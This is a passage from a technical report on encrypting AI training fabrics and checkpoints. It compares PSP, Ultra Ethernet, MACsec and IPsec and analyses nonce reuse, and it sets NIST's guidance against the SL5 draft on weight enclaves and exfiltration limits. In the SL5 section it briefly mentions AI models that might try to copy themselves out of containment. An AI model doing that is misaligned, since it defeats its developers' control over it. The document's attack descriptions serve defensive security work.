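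4. The sender encrypts its packets with the connection key and puts the index number in each header.
5. The receiving adapter reads the index number and calculates the connection key again.

The receiver needs the same small amount of key memory for a million connections as for ten. The sender still has to store its keys, but it can pass the right key to its adapter along with the data.

PSP has no standard way to exchange keys, and Linux supports it only for TCP connections, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*. An operator who wants PSP for RDMA therefore depends on the adapter maker's software. PSP also relies on the protocol inside it to reject replayed packets, according to slides from Netdev. RDMA's 24-bit sequence number is weak protection against replay because it repeats within a second on a fast link. An attacker could record a genuine packet and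 send it again when its number is reused.

Google Cloud says that PSP, combined with a method that avoids copying data in memory, tripled the throughput of TCP connections for one-megabyte requests. The gain came from reducing the processor's work, not from encryption itself, and RDMA already avoids most of that work.

Google's 1RMA adapter, which uses a different protocol from standard RDMA, provides a better measure for remote memory access. *1RMA* (Singhvi, Akella and colleagues, 2020) reports that the adapter could encrypt at 100 gigabits and 100 million operations per second, with little disruption when keys changed. Google already used the adapter in its production data centres.

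Ultra Ethernet, a new standard for AI networks, divides machines into secure domains, whose members share a group key. An adapter calculates the keys it needs from the group key, so it doesn't have to store one for each partner. In a job with 16,384 adapters, giving every pair its own key would require about 134 million keys.

The drawback is that every member must trust all the others, as heise's *Ultra Ethernet is ready* notes. An intruder who extracts the key from one member could decrypt captured traffic from the whole group. The operator would then have to remove that member and give the rest a new key. Smaller groups limit the damage, so separate jobs or customers should have separate domains.

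heise says that Ultra Ethernet encrypts every connection as standard, but *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* describes the security header as optional. Buyers should check that their products support it and that it is turned on. The header takes 12 or 16 bytes and the authentication tag another 16. The tag can replace a 4-byte checksum, so a packet with 4,096 bytes of data grows by less than 1%.

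When a queue is full, Ultra Ethernet switches can also strip a packet's contents and forward only the headers, which prompts the receiver to request the data again. This removes the authentication tag at the end of the packet, so the receiver can't verify the headers. A forged header-only packet couldn't change the model, but it might cause unnecessary retransmissions.

The Ultra Ethernet specification is still changing. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list a correction to the wording on how adapters create nonces in one of the key modes. Rambus sells encryption designs for Ultra Ethernet chips that it rates at up to 1.6 terabits per second, but this is the capacity of a component, not a speed measured in a cluster.

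*EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, proposes that a future version of the older IPsec protocol calculate keys much as PSP does. It lists large computing jobs as one use.

### What is available for native InfiniBand

MACsec protects Ethernet frames, while IPsec and PSP protect IP packets. Native InfiniBand traffic uses neither format, so none of the three can encrypt it directly. An operator can run IP traffic over InfiniBand and protect it with IPsec, but gradients normally travel as native RDMA.

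NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 adapter works with either 800-gigabit InfiniBand or two 400-gigabit Ethernet links. In its slides for Hot Chips (2025), a chip conference, NVIDIA advertises "line rate network encryption" without specifying whether it means InfiniBand or Ethernet. In the adapter's datasheet, NVIDIA (2025) lists IPsec, MACsec and PSP as the encryption features, and in the manual it includes MACsec among the Ethernet standards.

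sRDMA would work on native InfiniBand, but only if adapter makers built it in. Until then, operators of InfiniBand clusters have to protect the cables and switches physically and rely on the access keys described earlier, which travel in plaintext. They can still encrypt checkpoints before sending them. Gradients are much harder because they change at every step and the GPUs are often waiting for them.

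### Encryption in a switch and on an adapter

Some researchers have tried encrypting data in a switch, so that older adapters could benefit too. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) tested this with an Intel Tofino programmable switch and two servers with 40-gigabit adapters. Tofino has no encryption circuits, so the researchers replaced the AES calculations with large lookup tables. Each 16-byte AES block had to pass through the switch ten times.

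*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* reports encrypted throughput of at most 1.9 gigabits per second, with packets that carried 128 bytes of data. The same adapters reached 37.2 gigabits per second without encryption. With 256 bytes of data per packet, the switch lost 18% of the packets even at a very low rate, and the program for 384 bytes would not compile. A packet with 4,096 bytes would need 2,560 passes through the switch.

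The security was also weak. The switch used AES in its simplest mode (ECB), which always encrypts the same 16 bytes to the same result, so repeated values in a model, such as long runs of zeros, would remain visible as a pattern. The switch added no authentication tag, and the data travelled from the server to the switch in plaintext.

The method outperformed encryption on a server in the paper's experiment, but the server ran a Python script that managed only 45 megabits per second, far below what a processor can do with efficient software. The paper describes the method as viable for production, although Intel has been phasing out Tofino since 2025. The experiment mainly shows that a switch needs dedicated encryption circuits.

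Heer and colleagues got much better results with BALBOA by encrypting on the adapter itself, an AMD Alveo U55C card. The card encrypted at the full 100 gigabits per second and added 44 nanoseconds of latency. The encryption circuit used an estimated 0.36 watts.

The 2025 version of BALBOA used ECB, the weak mode in the switch experiment. The 2026 version uses counter mode, which hides repeated values but has no authentication tag. An attacker who can alter packets could therefore flip chosen bits in a gradient, as with UALink when authentication is off. BALBOA's overhead figures don't include the circuits needed to prevent this.

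The next table compares the speeds in these tests with an 800-gigabit port, the current speed of NVIDIA's Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switches.

| Test | Speed with encryption | Share of an 800-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|
| AES in a Tofino switch | 1.9 Gbit/s | 0.2% |
| sRDMA on a Stingray card | 25 Gbit/s | 3% |
| IPsec on a BlueField-2 | 86 Gbit/s | 11% |
| BALBOA | 100 Gbit/s | 12.5% |
| Google's 1RMA | 100 Gbit/s | 12.5% |

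NVIDIA's fastest adapters give each GPU 1.6 terabits per second, which would halve these shares. Most of the tests were limited by their hardware's link speed, so they don't rule out faster encryption. AES-GCM can process many blocks in parallel, and Semiconductor Engineering says that both MACsec and IPsec can reach terabit speeds. There is no independent test of a large training job on current adapters with encryption turned on.

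### When the packet counter runs out

AES-GCM needs a different nonce for every packet encrypted under the same key, and the simplest nonce is a counter. Fast links use up counter values quickly. An 800-gigabit-per-second link can send about 24.4 million packets per second with 4,096 bytes of data in each, ignoring headers.

| Length of counter | Time until it repeats |
|---|---|
| 24 bits | 0.7 seconds |
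| 32 bits | 2 minutes 56 seconds |
| 48 bits | 133 days |
| 64 bits | About 24,000 years |

Small packets use up a 32-bit counter faster. At the 200 million packets per second that ReDMArk cited for the ConnectX-5, it would run out in 21 seconds.

A repeated nonce is dangerous because of how AES-GCM encrypts. It uses the key and the nonce to generate a stream of bits, S, that looks random. It then combines this stream with the plaintext, P, using the exclusive-or operation (⊕), which flips a plaintext bit wherever the stream has a 1. The ciphertext is C = P ⊕ S. Two packets with the same key and nonce have the same stream, so an eavesdropper can cancel it out:

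C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If the eavesdropper knows one plaintext, perhaps because the packet contains zeros or text from a public dataset, he can immediately calculate the other. Even if he knows neither, the combination can reveal a lot about both.

Reusing a nonce also breaks authentication. AES-GCM calculates each packet's tag from the ciphertext, a secret value H that depends only on the key, and a mask that depends on the key and the nonce. When two packets share a nonce, their masks are the same, so XORing the two tags cancels the masks and leaves an equation in which H is the only unknown. An attacker can solve this equation, usually narrowing H to a few possible values, and can then alter other packets and calculate valid tags for them until the key changes.

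A longer counter solves the problem and need not make packets bigger. In sRDMA, both adapters keep a 64-bit counter, but each packet carries only the lowest 24 bits. The receiver works out the rest from earlier packets. If the last packet carried 16,777,215, the highest possible value, and the next carries 0, the lower bits have started again, so the receiver adds one to the upper part. IPsec and MACsec have similar 64-bit options, which operators with fast links should enable.

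Changing the key before the counter repeats also works, because a nonce has to be unique only among packets encrypted with the same key. But with a 32-bit counter on a busy 800-gigabit link, the adapters would need a new key at least every three minutes, or more than 26,000 times in a 54-day training run. With a 64-bit counter, the operator can change keys once a day to limit how much traffic a stolen key can decrypt.

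The receiver has to accept the old key for a while after each change, or it would reject packets already in transit. PSP adapters keep two device keys, and a bit in each packet shows which one applies. Administrators usually replace the device key daily, and each connection has to get a new key before the device key it relies on has been replaced twice. Training jobs keep the same connections open for weeks, so their software must be able to renew keys without stopping the job.

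Restarts and clock changes can also cause repeated nonces. If an adapter restarts its counter at zero, it must also choose a new key. PSP adapters can take their nonces from a precise clock, but according to the Netdev slides, setting the clock back could produce the same value twice. Thousands of adapters sharing a group key might all start counting from zero, so the scheme has to give each sender a separate key or put the sender's identity into the nonce.

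### Four places to encrypt a checkpoint

Encrypted network traffic becomes plaintext when it reaches the storage server, so stored checkpoints need separate protection. The operator can add it in four places.

A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it writes, using a key that never leaves the drive. An administrator can set it to stay locked after a power cut until the server supplies a password. Without a password, the drive still encrypts the data but decrypts it for anyone who plugs it in. The encryption circuits keep up with the drive, so encryption barely slows it. The drive can also erase itself instantly by destroying its key, which makes even the data that ordinary deletion leaves behind unreadable.

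The storage server can encrypt data before sending it to the drives. This allows separate keys for different customers or buckets, but the server receives checkpoints in plaintext and decrypts them whenever someone with permission asks.

An adapter or DPU on the training node can encrypt data on its way to storage without giving the storage server the key, so the server keeps only ciphertext. With IPsec, by contrast, the server's adapter decrypts the data on arrival.

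Finally, the training job can encrypt the checkpoint itself before the data leaves the node. The table shows which attackers each method stops.

| Attacker | Self-encrypting drive | Storage server | Adapter on the training node | Training job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who removes a drive | Yes, if the drive locks | Yes, if the key is elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who taps the storage network | No | No | Yes | Yes |
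| A storage administrator | No | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| A thief with a stolen storage credential | No | No | Yes, unless he can use an adapter that has the key | Yes, unless the credential also gives access to the key |
| An intruder with root on the training node | No | No | No | No |

None of the methods stops someone with permission to delete files from destroying a checkpoint.

Drives and storage adapters commonly use AES-XTS, a disk encryption mode that uses each block's position on the disk in place of a nonce. The encrypted data is exactly the same size as the original, which leaves no room for an authentication tag, so the developer still needs signed hashes, as with Lustre's client-side encryption. Without them, an attacker could even restore an older version of a block unnoticed.

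### Encryption by the training job

Evaluation and fine-tuning jobs usually need to read a training job's checkpoints, so they also need access to the encryption key. The common solution is a separate key service. The training job generates a random data key, encrypts the checkpoint with it, and sends the data key to the service, which encrypts it under a master key that never leaves the service. The job then stores the encrypted data key next to the checkpoint. To load the checkpoint, another program sends the encrypted data key to the service, which checks the program's identity and returns the decrypted data key.

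A server's processor is fast enough to encrypt checkpoints. In ByteDance's run on 8,960 GPUs, a server with eight GPUs would save about 5 gigabytes per checkpoint. At the 3.6 gigabytes per second that Heer and colleagues measured on an older processor, encryption would take about 1.4 seconds. Training can continue during encryption if the job has already copied the checkpoint to main memory and saves it in the background. GPUDirect Storage skips main memory, so a job that uses it would have to encrypt on the GPU or the adapter.

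Checkpoint encryption must also avoid repeating a nonce under the same key. If thousands of nodes share a data key and each numbers its blocks from zero, their nonces will repeat. Restarts can also cause repeats. For example, a job might save step 10,000, crash, go back to step 9,000 and later save step 10,000 again with slightly different weights. A nonce based on the step and block number would be the same both times, and anyone with both copies could start to cancel out the encryption. The job can avoid both problems by creating a new data key for every save and deriving a separate key for each file from it.

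The developer should also avoid requesting a separate key for every file, because loading a checkpoint of 27,000 files would then send 27,000 requests to the key service at about the same time. Using one key per checkpoint requires far fewer requests and still lets the developer destroy the key to a single old checkpoint.

### Why stolen credentials defeat most encryption

Cloud object stores commonly encrypt everything they hold, but a store that has the key will decrypt a checkpoint for a thief with a stolen credential. TLS protects the download from eavesdroppers but does not prevent this theft.

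Encryption by the training job also fails if one credential gives access to both the storage bucket and the key service. Administrators can easily set this up by accident, because they often give one role all the permissions a job needs. It is safer to use separate credentials and configure the key service to accept requests only from approved machines. The service can also limit how many keys each job may request.

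Even encryption has limits when an outside company has to process the data. If Cursor had encrypted the records it shared with Fireworks, it would also have had to give Fireworks the decryption keys, and the intruder might have found both.

### Is encryption nearly free?

Adapter makers say that encryption in hardware adds almost no overhead, and the measurements partly support them. BALBOA's 0.36 watts at 100 gigabits per second would become 5.7 watts at 1.6 terabits per second if power rose in proportion. That is about half a percent of the power used by a current data-centre GPU, which can exceed 1,000 watts. A purpose-built chip should need less power than BALBOA's reconfigurable one, although authentication would add some.

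The extra delay is also small for training. Encrypting and decrypting with BALBOA would add about 88 nanoseconds if both take the same time. In the Tofino experiment, an unencrypted RDMA write took 740 nanoseconds, so a very short message could take 12% longer. The delay would hardly affect a block of gradients that takes several milliseconds to send.

The evidence against full-speed encryption comes from tests of whole systems. Software encryption cut Lustre's read speed by 81% in one small test. Confidential computing made training steps 11% to 24% longer on a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, and it also blocked GPUDirect RDMA. These losses came from slow software, communication between GPUs and routing data around hardware that didn't yet support encryption. The low overhead measured for encryption on an adapter can still be right, but the slowdown an operator sees depends on the whole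 system.

Encryption can also hide information that switches use. Switches often use UDP port numbers to spread traffic over several paths, and IPsec normally hides them. A switch also can't check encrypted RDMA fields, as Bedrock does with readable ones. The greatest loss may be the switches' ability to sum gradients. When switches do this, each accelerator sends its gradients only once, whereas in a common form of all-reduce without it, each accelerator sends almost twice as much data. Giving up this feature for end-to-end encryption could therefore nearly double the network traffic for the same operation. MACsec avoids this, but only because it lets the switches read everything.

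Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* recommends combining MACsec, IPsec and Ultra Ethernet security, since each protects a different part of the path. This makes sense for traffic between sites, but inside a single guarded building, a second layer adds less protection and gives the operator another set of keys to manage.

Key management may be the most demanding part of encryption. Operators must distribute keys to thousands of adapters, replace them on schedule, remove compromised machines and keep the key service running. If a failed key change stopped a job on 16,384 GPUs for ten minutes, it would waste about 2,700 GPU-hours. Ultra Ethernet security makes packets longer, but this would waste about the same amount over a whole day, even if the network were the only limit on training speed.

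Developers should encrypt checkpoints on the training node before they encrypt network traffic, because checkpoint encryption needs no new network hardware, works on InfiniBand as well as Ethernet, and protects complete copies of the model that may remain in storage for years. A developer whose Ethernet adapters already support encryption also has good reason to try it on a small part of the cluster and measure its effect on real training steps.

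## What NIST and the SL5 draft require of fabrics and checkpoints

Hardware can now encrypt much of what a training cluster sends and stores, and three documents from 2026 give developers very different advice on when that protection is worth using. NIST published two, one on supercomputers and one on AI data centres. The third is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

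### Three documents and whom they bind

Two of the documents adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. A control is a requirement, such as authenticating devices before they connect, and often has blanks that each organisation fills in. NIST groups the controls into baselines for systems of low, moderate and high impact. An overlay adapts the controls to a particular kind of system.

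NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (SP 800-234; Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) came out in its final form on 4 May 2026. It starts from the moderate baseline and adapts 60 controls to supercomputers, including those that train AI models. Staff from four US national laboratories and the Defense Department's supercomputing programme helped write it. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) published the text of the controls a year earlier, in a draft under the same title. The final version has the same baseline and number of adapted controls, but some of the wording may differ.

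SP 800-239, the July draft by Guo and Tomlinson, analyses threats to AI data centres and suggests solutions. It contains no controls because NIST intends it as groundwork for later guidelines. NIST accepted comments until 25 September and does not appear to have published a revised version since.

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the SL5 standard in March. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features.

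US federal agencies must apply controls from SP 800-53 to most of their systems, though separate rules cover national security systems. The overlay helps agencies apply those controls to supercomputers. Private companies can use NIST's publications voluntarily, and the SL5 draft is not binding on anyone. A customer could still contractually require a supplier to follow any of the three documents.

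The table compares what they ask for. The supercomputing column follows the 2025 draft.

| Subject | Supercomputing overlay | AI data centre draft | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic inside the cluster | May stay unencrypted on a private network | No requirement specific to the fabric | Encryption and detection of changes on every chip-to-chip link |
| Device authentication | The standard control; the operator chooses the devices | Continuous authentication of every device, as a general principle | Accelerators authenticate one another, using keys built into the hardware |
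| Stored data | Protection may differ between storage systems, to allow for performance | Operators should classify data and models by their security needs | Weights stay encrypted outside the accelerator |
| Integrity | Checks cover system software, not users' files | Recovery from faults should not compromise integrity; no method given | Accelerators run only signed code |
| Links to other sites | The standard encryption requirement | A warning about interception; no specific remedy | Two encryption devices in series, and no direct link between the most sensitive areas |

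### What the supercomputing overlay allows

The overlay relies on a plan that divides a supercomputer into zones for access, management, computing and storage. Guo (2024) explained that each zone faces different threats and may need different guidance. Users log in through the access zone, and the scheduler then assigns them nodes in the computing zone.

Connections from outside need ordinary encryption. Guo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that encrypting traffic inside the system might not be practical yet, but they expected it to become feasible as hardware and software improved. An operator who can't encrypt internal traffic may use a compensating control, a different measure that reduces the same risk. Guo and colleagues give the example of a private network that outsiders can't send packets to.

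A private network keeps outsiders off the fabric, but the attackers in ReDMArk and NeVerMore were already inside. Device authentication could help against some of these attackers. The overlay includes the standard control for it, IA-3, but adds no guidance for supercomputers. NIST's explanation of IA-3 mentions network addresses as one way to identify a device, and lets organisations limit the control to certain devices because authentication is difficult at large scale. An operator could therefore formally meet the control while relying on addresses that an attacker can forge.

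The rules for users have a similar weakness. Users need multi-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof, such as a security key) to enter the system. They can then move between nodes without repeating it, but changing identity should require it again. Lustre's default settings can't enforce this against root on a client, so the operator needs one of the stronger settings described earlier.

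Guo and colleagues give operators more discretion over stored data, letting them choose different protection for different storage systems based on performance and risk. The overlay keeps the standard control on encrypting stored data, SC-28(1), unchanged, so it does not exempt checkpoints as it does internal traffic. However, that control lets each organisation decide which data to encrypt, and the overlay does not specify that checkpoints should be included.

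Integrity checks apply to system software and firmware but not to files that users manage, which would normally include checkpoints. Guo and colleagues point out that a parallel file system is too large to check regularly in full. This is a good reason not to scan petabytes of old data, but a developer can still use signed hashes to check a single checkpoint as a job loads it, with little overhead.

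The advice on logging may be less suitable for protecting models. Because supercomputers produce so many log entries, Guo and colleagues tell operators to prioritize logs from the management zone, then the access zone, with storage and computing last. That order makes sense for catching an intruder who is trying to take over the system, but it is worse for catching someone who copies weights with a valid account, since the storage logs may hold the only record of the copying. An operator could follow the general order but give higher priority to logs for the directories that hold checkpoints.

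Under the overlay, operators should also clear a GPU's memory before assigning it to another user, which would remove the remnants of data that Guo and Tomlinson warn about. Ordinary users should not be able to log in to storage servers. Administrators should reach the management zone by a separate path from users, which would make flaws in the fabric's management software harder to exploit.

The allowances for performance also cover security updates. A job may run past an update deadline, and Guo and colleagues say only that such cases need special handling. In a 54-day training run, a delayed update could leave a known flaw open for weeks. The operator has to weigh that risk against the disruption of stopping, although a job that saves regular checkpoints loses little work in a planned restart.

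The overlay is also a general starting point. Guo and colleagues note that a system shared by several tenants may need its own overlay. A cloud company that rents out GPUs therefore can't treat the advice on private networks as sufficient for customers who don't trust each other.

### What the AI data centre draft leaves open

Guo and Tomlinson describe the fabric in some detail but focus mainly on speed. They explain how gradients, parameters and checkpoints travel over RDMA, and why operators need high bandwidth and well-tuned congestion control. Among the factors in choosing a network, they list cost and keeping one customer's workload from affecting another's performance. They do not discuss R_Keys, partition keys or the subnet manager, or explain how one adapter should verify another.

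Elsewhere, the SL5 draft recommends zero trust, an approach that assumes breaches will happen and continuously checks every user, device and program. Applying this to RDMA would be a large change, but the draft does not explain whether to check each connection or each packet, which device should do the checking, or what an operator should do if the hardware can't do this.

Zero trust would make it harder for an attacker who has compromised one component to reach other nodes and storage systems. Guo and Tomlinson go too far in writing that it prevents the attacker from stealing a model. If the compromised component is a training node that is authorized to read the weights, the attacker can pass the same checks as the genuine job.

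Guo and Tomlinson treat checkpoints mainly as a way to recover from faults. They want recovery systems that can work around broken hardware without compromising the security or integrity of the job, and they suggest ways to restart only the affected part. They also name model theft as a major threat and recommend classifying raw data, intermediate data and models by how much protection each needs. However, they give no rules on who may read a checkpoint, how long to keep it or how to verify it before a restart.

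The section on training across several data centres has the same limitation. It warns that attackers could intercept traffic on long-distance links or insert themselves between the sites, but the recommendations include no measure specifically for those links. Encryption is mentioned as one of several layers of protection in a discussion of privacy law and regulated data.

The draft omits these details partly because Guo and Tomlinson set out to find where AI data centres differ from supercomputers, so that NIST can write detailed guidelines later. They also exclude buildings, power, cooling, staff and the wider supply chain, which NIST plans to cover separately. Until the guidelines appear, an operator can use the draft as a list of dangers but not as a configuration guide.

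### RAND's five levels

SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest of five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, a US research organisation. RAND's researchers derived the levels by identifying 38 ways to attack a developer and estimating how feasible each would be for different attackers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional but opportunistic attackers, and level 3 criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading states, and level 5 their top-priority ones.

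Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker at level 5 as the equivalent of 1,000 experts who have years to work, up to $1 billion, and skills years ahead of public knowledge. They mainly have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose models a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage. They also mention AI models that might try to copy themselves out, but leave specific defences against this for later versions.

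The Task Force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to level 5 within six months, but it does not ask them to adopt it today. It began with long-term measures because nobody can add a new security feature to a finished chip or quickly rebuild a data centre as a shielded facility.

### Weight enclaves

Under the SL5 draft, a developer keeps its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. That network contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated areas for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Training, fine-tuning and running the model all take place in these enclaves. Programmers can't experiment interactively in an enclave, and all code must pass tests and be signed before it runs there. Research code that hasn't been fully reviewed runs elsewhere on the network, under tight restrictions.

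This would require developers to move every evaluation or fine-tuning job that loads a checkpoint into an enclave, with signed code, or run it through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. Engineers could no longer copy a checkpoint to a convenient server to try something out.

Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how fast data can leave. The limit must be low enough to make copying the weights impractically slow, even if nobody notices the attempt. If a thief has compressed Llama 3 405B to 200 gigabytes and the developer wants the theft to take at least a year, the whole enclave can send out only about 51 kilobits per second. At four bytes per token, that is about 1,600 tokens of text a second, which is less than the output of four GPUs in Asad and Grunseid's inference test.

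A larger model would allow a higher limit, and text can be compressed, but the example shows why the limit suits internal research better than a service with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only results or high-level plans, without the model's written reasoning. They acknowledge that the method fails if the enclave has to send out nearly as much data as the model contains.

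Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Larger transfers between enclaves must go on encrypted drives. This is workable for checkpoints, since a full 5.7-terabyte checkpoint of Llama 3 405B would fit on one large solid-state drive. It is much less workable for gradients, though Thiergart and colleagues speculate about sites exchanging them by courier once a day. A step takes about 20 seconds in Meta's system for 100,000 GPUs, so one daily delivery would replace about 4,300 exchanges. Training this way would need a different method and might give worse results.

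Other connections between facilities need two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's device does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether even this would stop the attackers they have in mind.

### Decryption only inside the accelerator

Encryption by an ordinary training job leaves the weights readable to an intruder with root on the node. The SL5 draft addresses this by treating the server around the accelerator as untrusted. Weights would enter and leave an accelerator like this:

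1. The accelerator proves its identity and the state of its firmware to the system that holds the data. The host can't read or forge the keys it uses.
2. The encrypted data arrives, possibly through the host's memory.
3. The accelerator blocks the host from the part of its own memory that will hold the decrypted data.
4. It decrypts the data and runs the calculation.
5. It encrypts anything that has to leave, and only then lets the host read that memory again.

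Accelerators must also authenticate one another before they exchange data, without relying on the host to confirm their identities. Every link between chips needs encryption that both hides the data and detects changes to it. UALink's optional authentication would therefore become mandatory.

For a checkpoint, the rule means the GPU encrypts its share before the data reaches main memory. The local drive, Lustre server, object store and backups would then hold only ciphertext. An attacker with root access or a stolen storage credential would get nothing useful, as long as the key service releases keys only to approved accelerators. The attacker could still delete checkpoints or withhold them from a restart, and might also substitute an older one if the loader doesn't check the step number.

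A strict reading of the SL5 draft would also rule out summing gradients in switches, as SHARP and UALink 2.0 do, though the draft does not discuss this case.

### What current accelerators lack

Thiergart and colleagues find that commercial accelerators fall short in several ways. NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the server's processor to verify code and isolate memory. The SL5 draft also requires protection against tampering wherever the chip holds unencrypted data, which is more protection against physical attacks than manufacturers promise.

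Another gap is that permitted operations can be combined to leak the weights. An accelerator might block the host from reading the weights but still accept its instructions. A compromised host could then order one approved operation that copies part of the weights into a results buffer, and another that exports the results. Checking each program's signature would not detect this. One proposed solution is for the firmware to accept operations only in an approved order, as in the Ascend-CC research design. The other is to merge many operations into one large program and verify that it can't leak the weights. The second solution doesn't need the manufacturer's cooperation, but may give the developer a lot more work.

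The draft therefore describes some products that nobody can buy yet. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to negotiate with manufacturers while chips are still in design, but few developers have enough influence to do so alone. When the chips arrive, developers should test a sample to confirm, for example, that the host can't read protected memory and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware.

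### Where existing standards fall short

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, published its gap analysis in February 2026, before either NIST document. Its researchers compared widely used security standards with the needs of a single-owner data centre that trains frontier models. They concluded that the standards still work for the ordinary computer systems they were written for, but that AI developers have to improvise whatever the standards don't cover.

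One reason is that most data in a training cluster moves between accelerators, while conventional security concentrates on data entering and leaving a building and places firewalls and monitors at the boundary. The Foundation finds that accelerator fabrics lack the points where a conventional standard would have the operator inspect traffic or enforce a rule.

That gap may be narrower than it sounds for the scale-out network, because Bedrock and JANUS can check RDMA packets there. But neither would cover data that passes between two GPUs over NVLink, and both are research systems. A standard could call for operators to place checks at the edge of the fabric and in front of storage, where there is less traffic, but it could not yet require full inspection of every link.

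The Foundation points out that a checkpoint is both a means of recovery and a portable copy of the model. Backup standards mostly aim to ensure that a copy survives, while protecting against theft requires few copies and strict access. Its researchers recommend defining weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets, and agreeing on names for incidents such as checkpoint manipulation. Without agreed names, an operator may record the theft of a model as ordinary unauthorised file access.

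The SL5 draft also recommends starting from NIST's high-impact baseline, whereas the supercomputing overlay uses the moderate one. NIST reserves the high baseline for systems whose failure could do severe or catastrophic harm. The case for using it is much stronger for a cluster that holds a model worth billions of dollars than for a university's shared supercomputer, which may not need it. This is another reason to modify the overlay before applying it to a frontier developer.

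### Isolation or protection of every link

These documents differ on whether a cluster's interior can be trusted. The supercomputing overlay by Guo and colleagues accepts isolation as a substitute for encrypting internal traffic. Some suppliers and operators reason similarly when they treat InfiniBand as physically secure or let only managed nodes mount Lustre.

Their case is mainly practical. Many fabrics have no built-in encryption, and where it exists, whole-system tests have shown real slowdowns. Key failures can also stop a job. An organisation that owns the cluster, guards the building and controls root access has already excluded most of the people who could tap a link. The draft overlay contains no measurements or attack records to show how well isolation works, so the argument rests largely on the experience of those who run such systems.

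That experience includes failures, such as when Los Alamos opened its device file to every user. A private network would not have protected against this, because the users were already on it.

Thiergart and colleagues take the opposite position for the most sensitive models. They assume that some node, supplier or employee will eventually fail, and want a separate barrier around each link and each copy. Guo and Tomlinson make the same assumption in their section on zero trust but don't draw the same conclusions for the fabric. Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for contributing, but those named do not necessarily agree with the draft.

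The evidence on this side is mostly threat analysis and laboratory attacks. There appears to be no public case of someone stealing a model by tapping a training fabric. In the Microsoft and Fireworks cases, the problem was a URL or credential that gave access to storage, and encrypting the fabric would have made no difference. This is a stronger argument for protecting every copy of a model than for encrypting every fabric link. However, a passive tap leaves few traces, and the states that could install one would not announce it.

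The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. The SL5 draft also relies on isolation, in a far stricter form than most supercomputers use. Guo, the NIST overlay's lead author, said in a talk reported in GovCIO Media's *AWS Summit* that efficient encryption could improve the security of supercomputers without affecting performance.

The remaining dispute is over which attacker to plan for, and how early. A developer with its own guarded cluster, worried mainly about criminals, can reasonably leave traffic inside one building unencrypted if it encrypts its checkpoints and stores the keys separately. That reasoning doesn't apply to clusters shared by several customers or to cables between sites, and it is weak against a state that can recruit a technician. A developer that expects to face such a state in 2029 can't wait for proof of an attack before asking for better chips, because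 the chips it will use then are already being designed.
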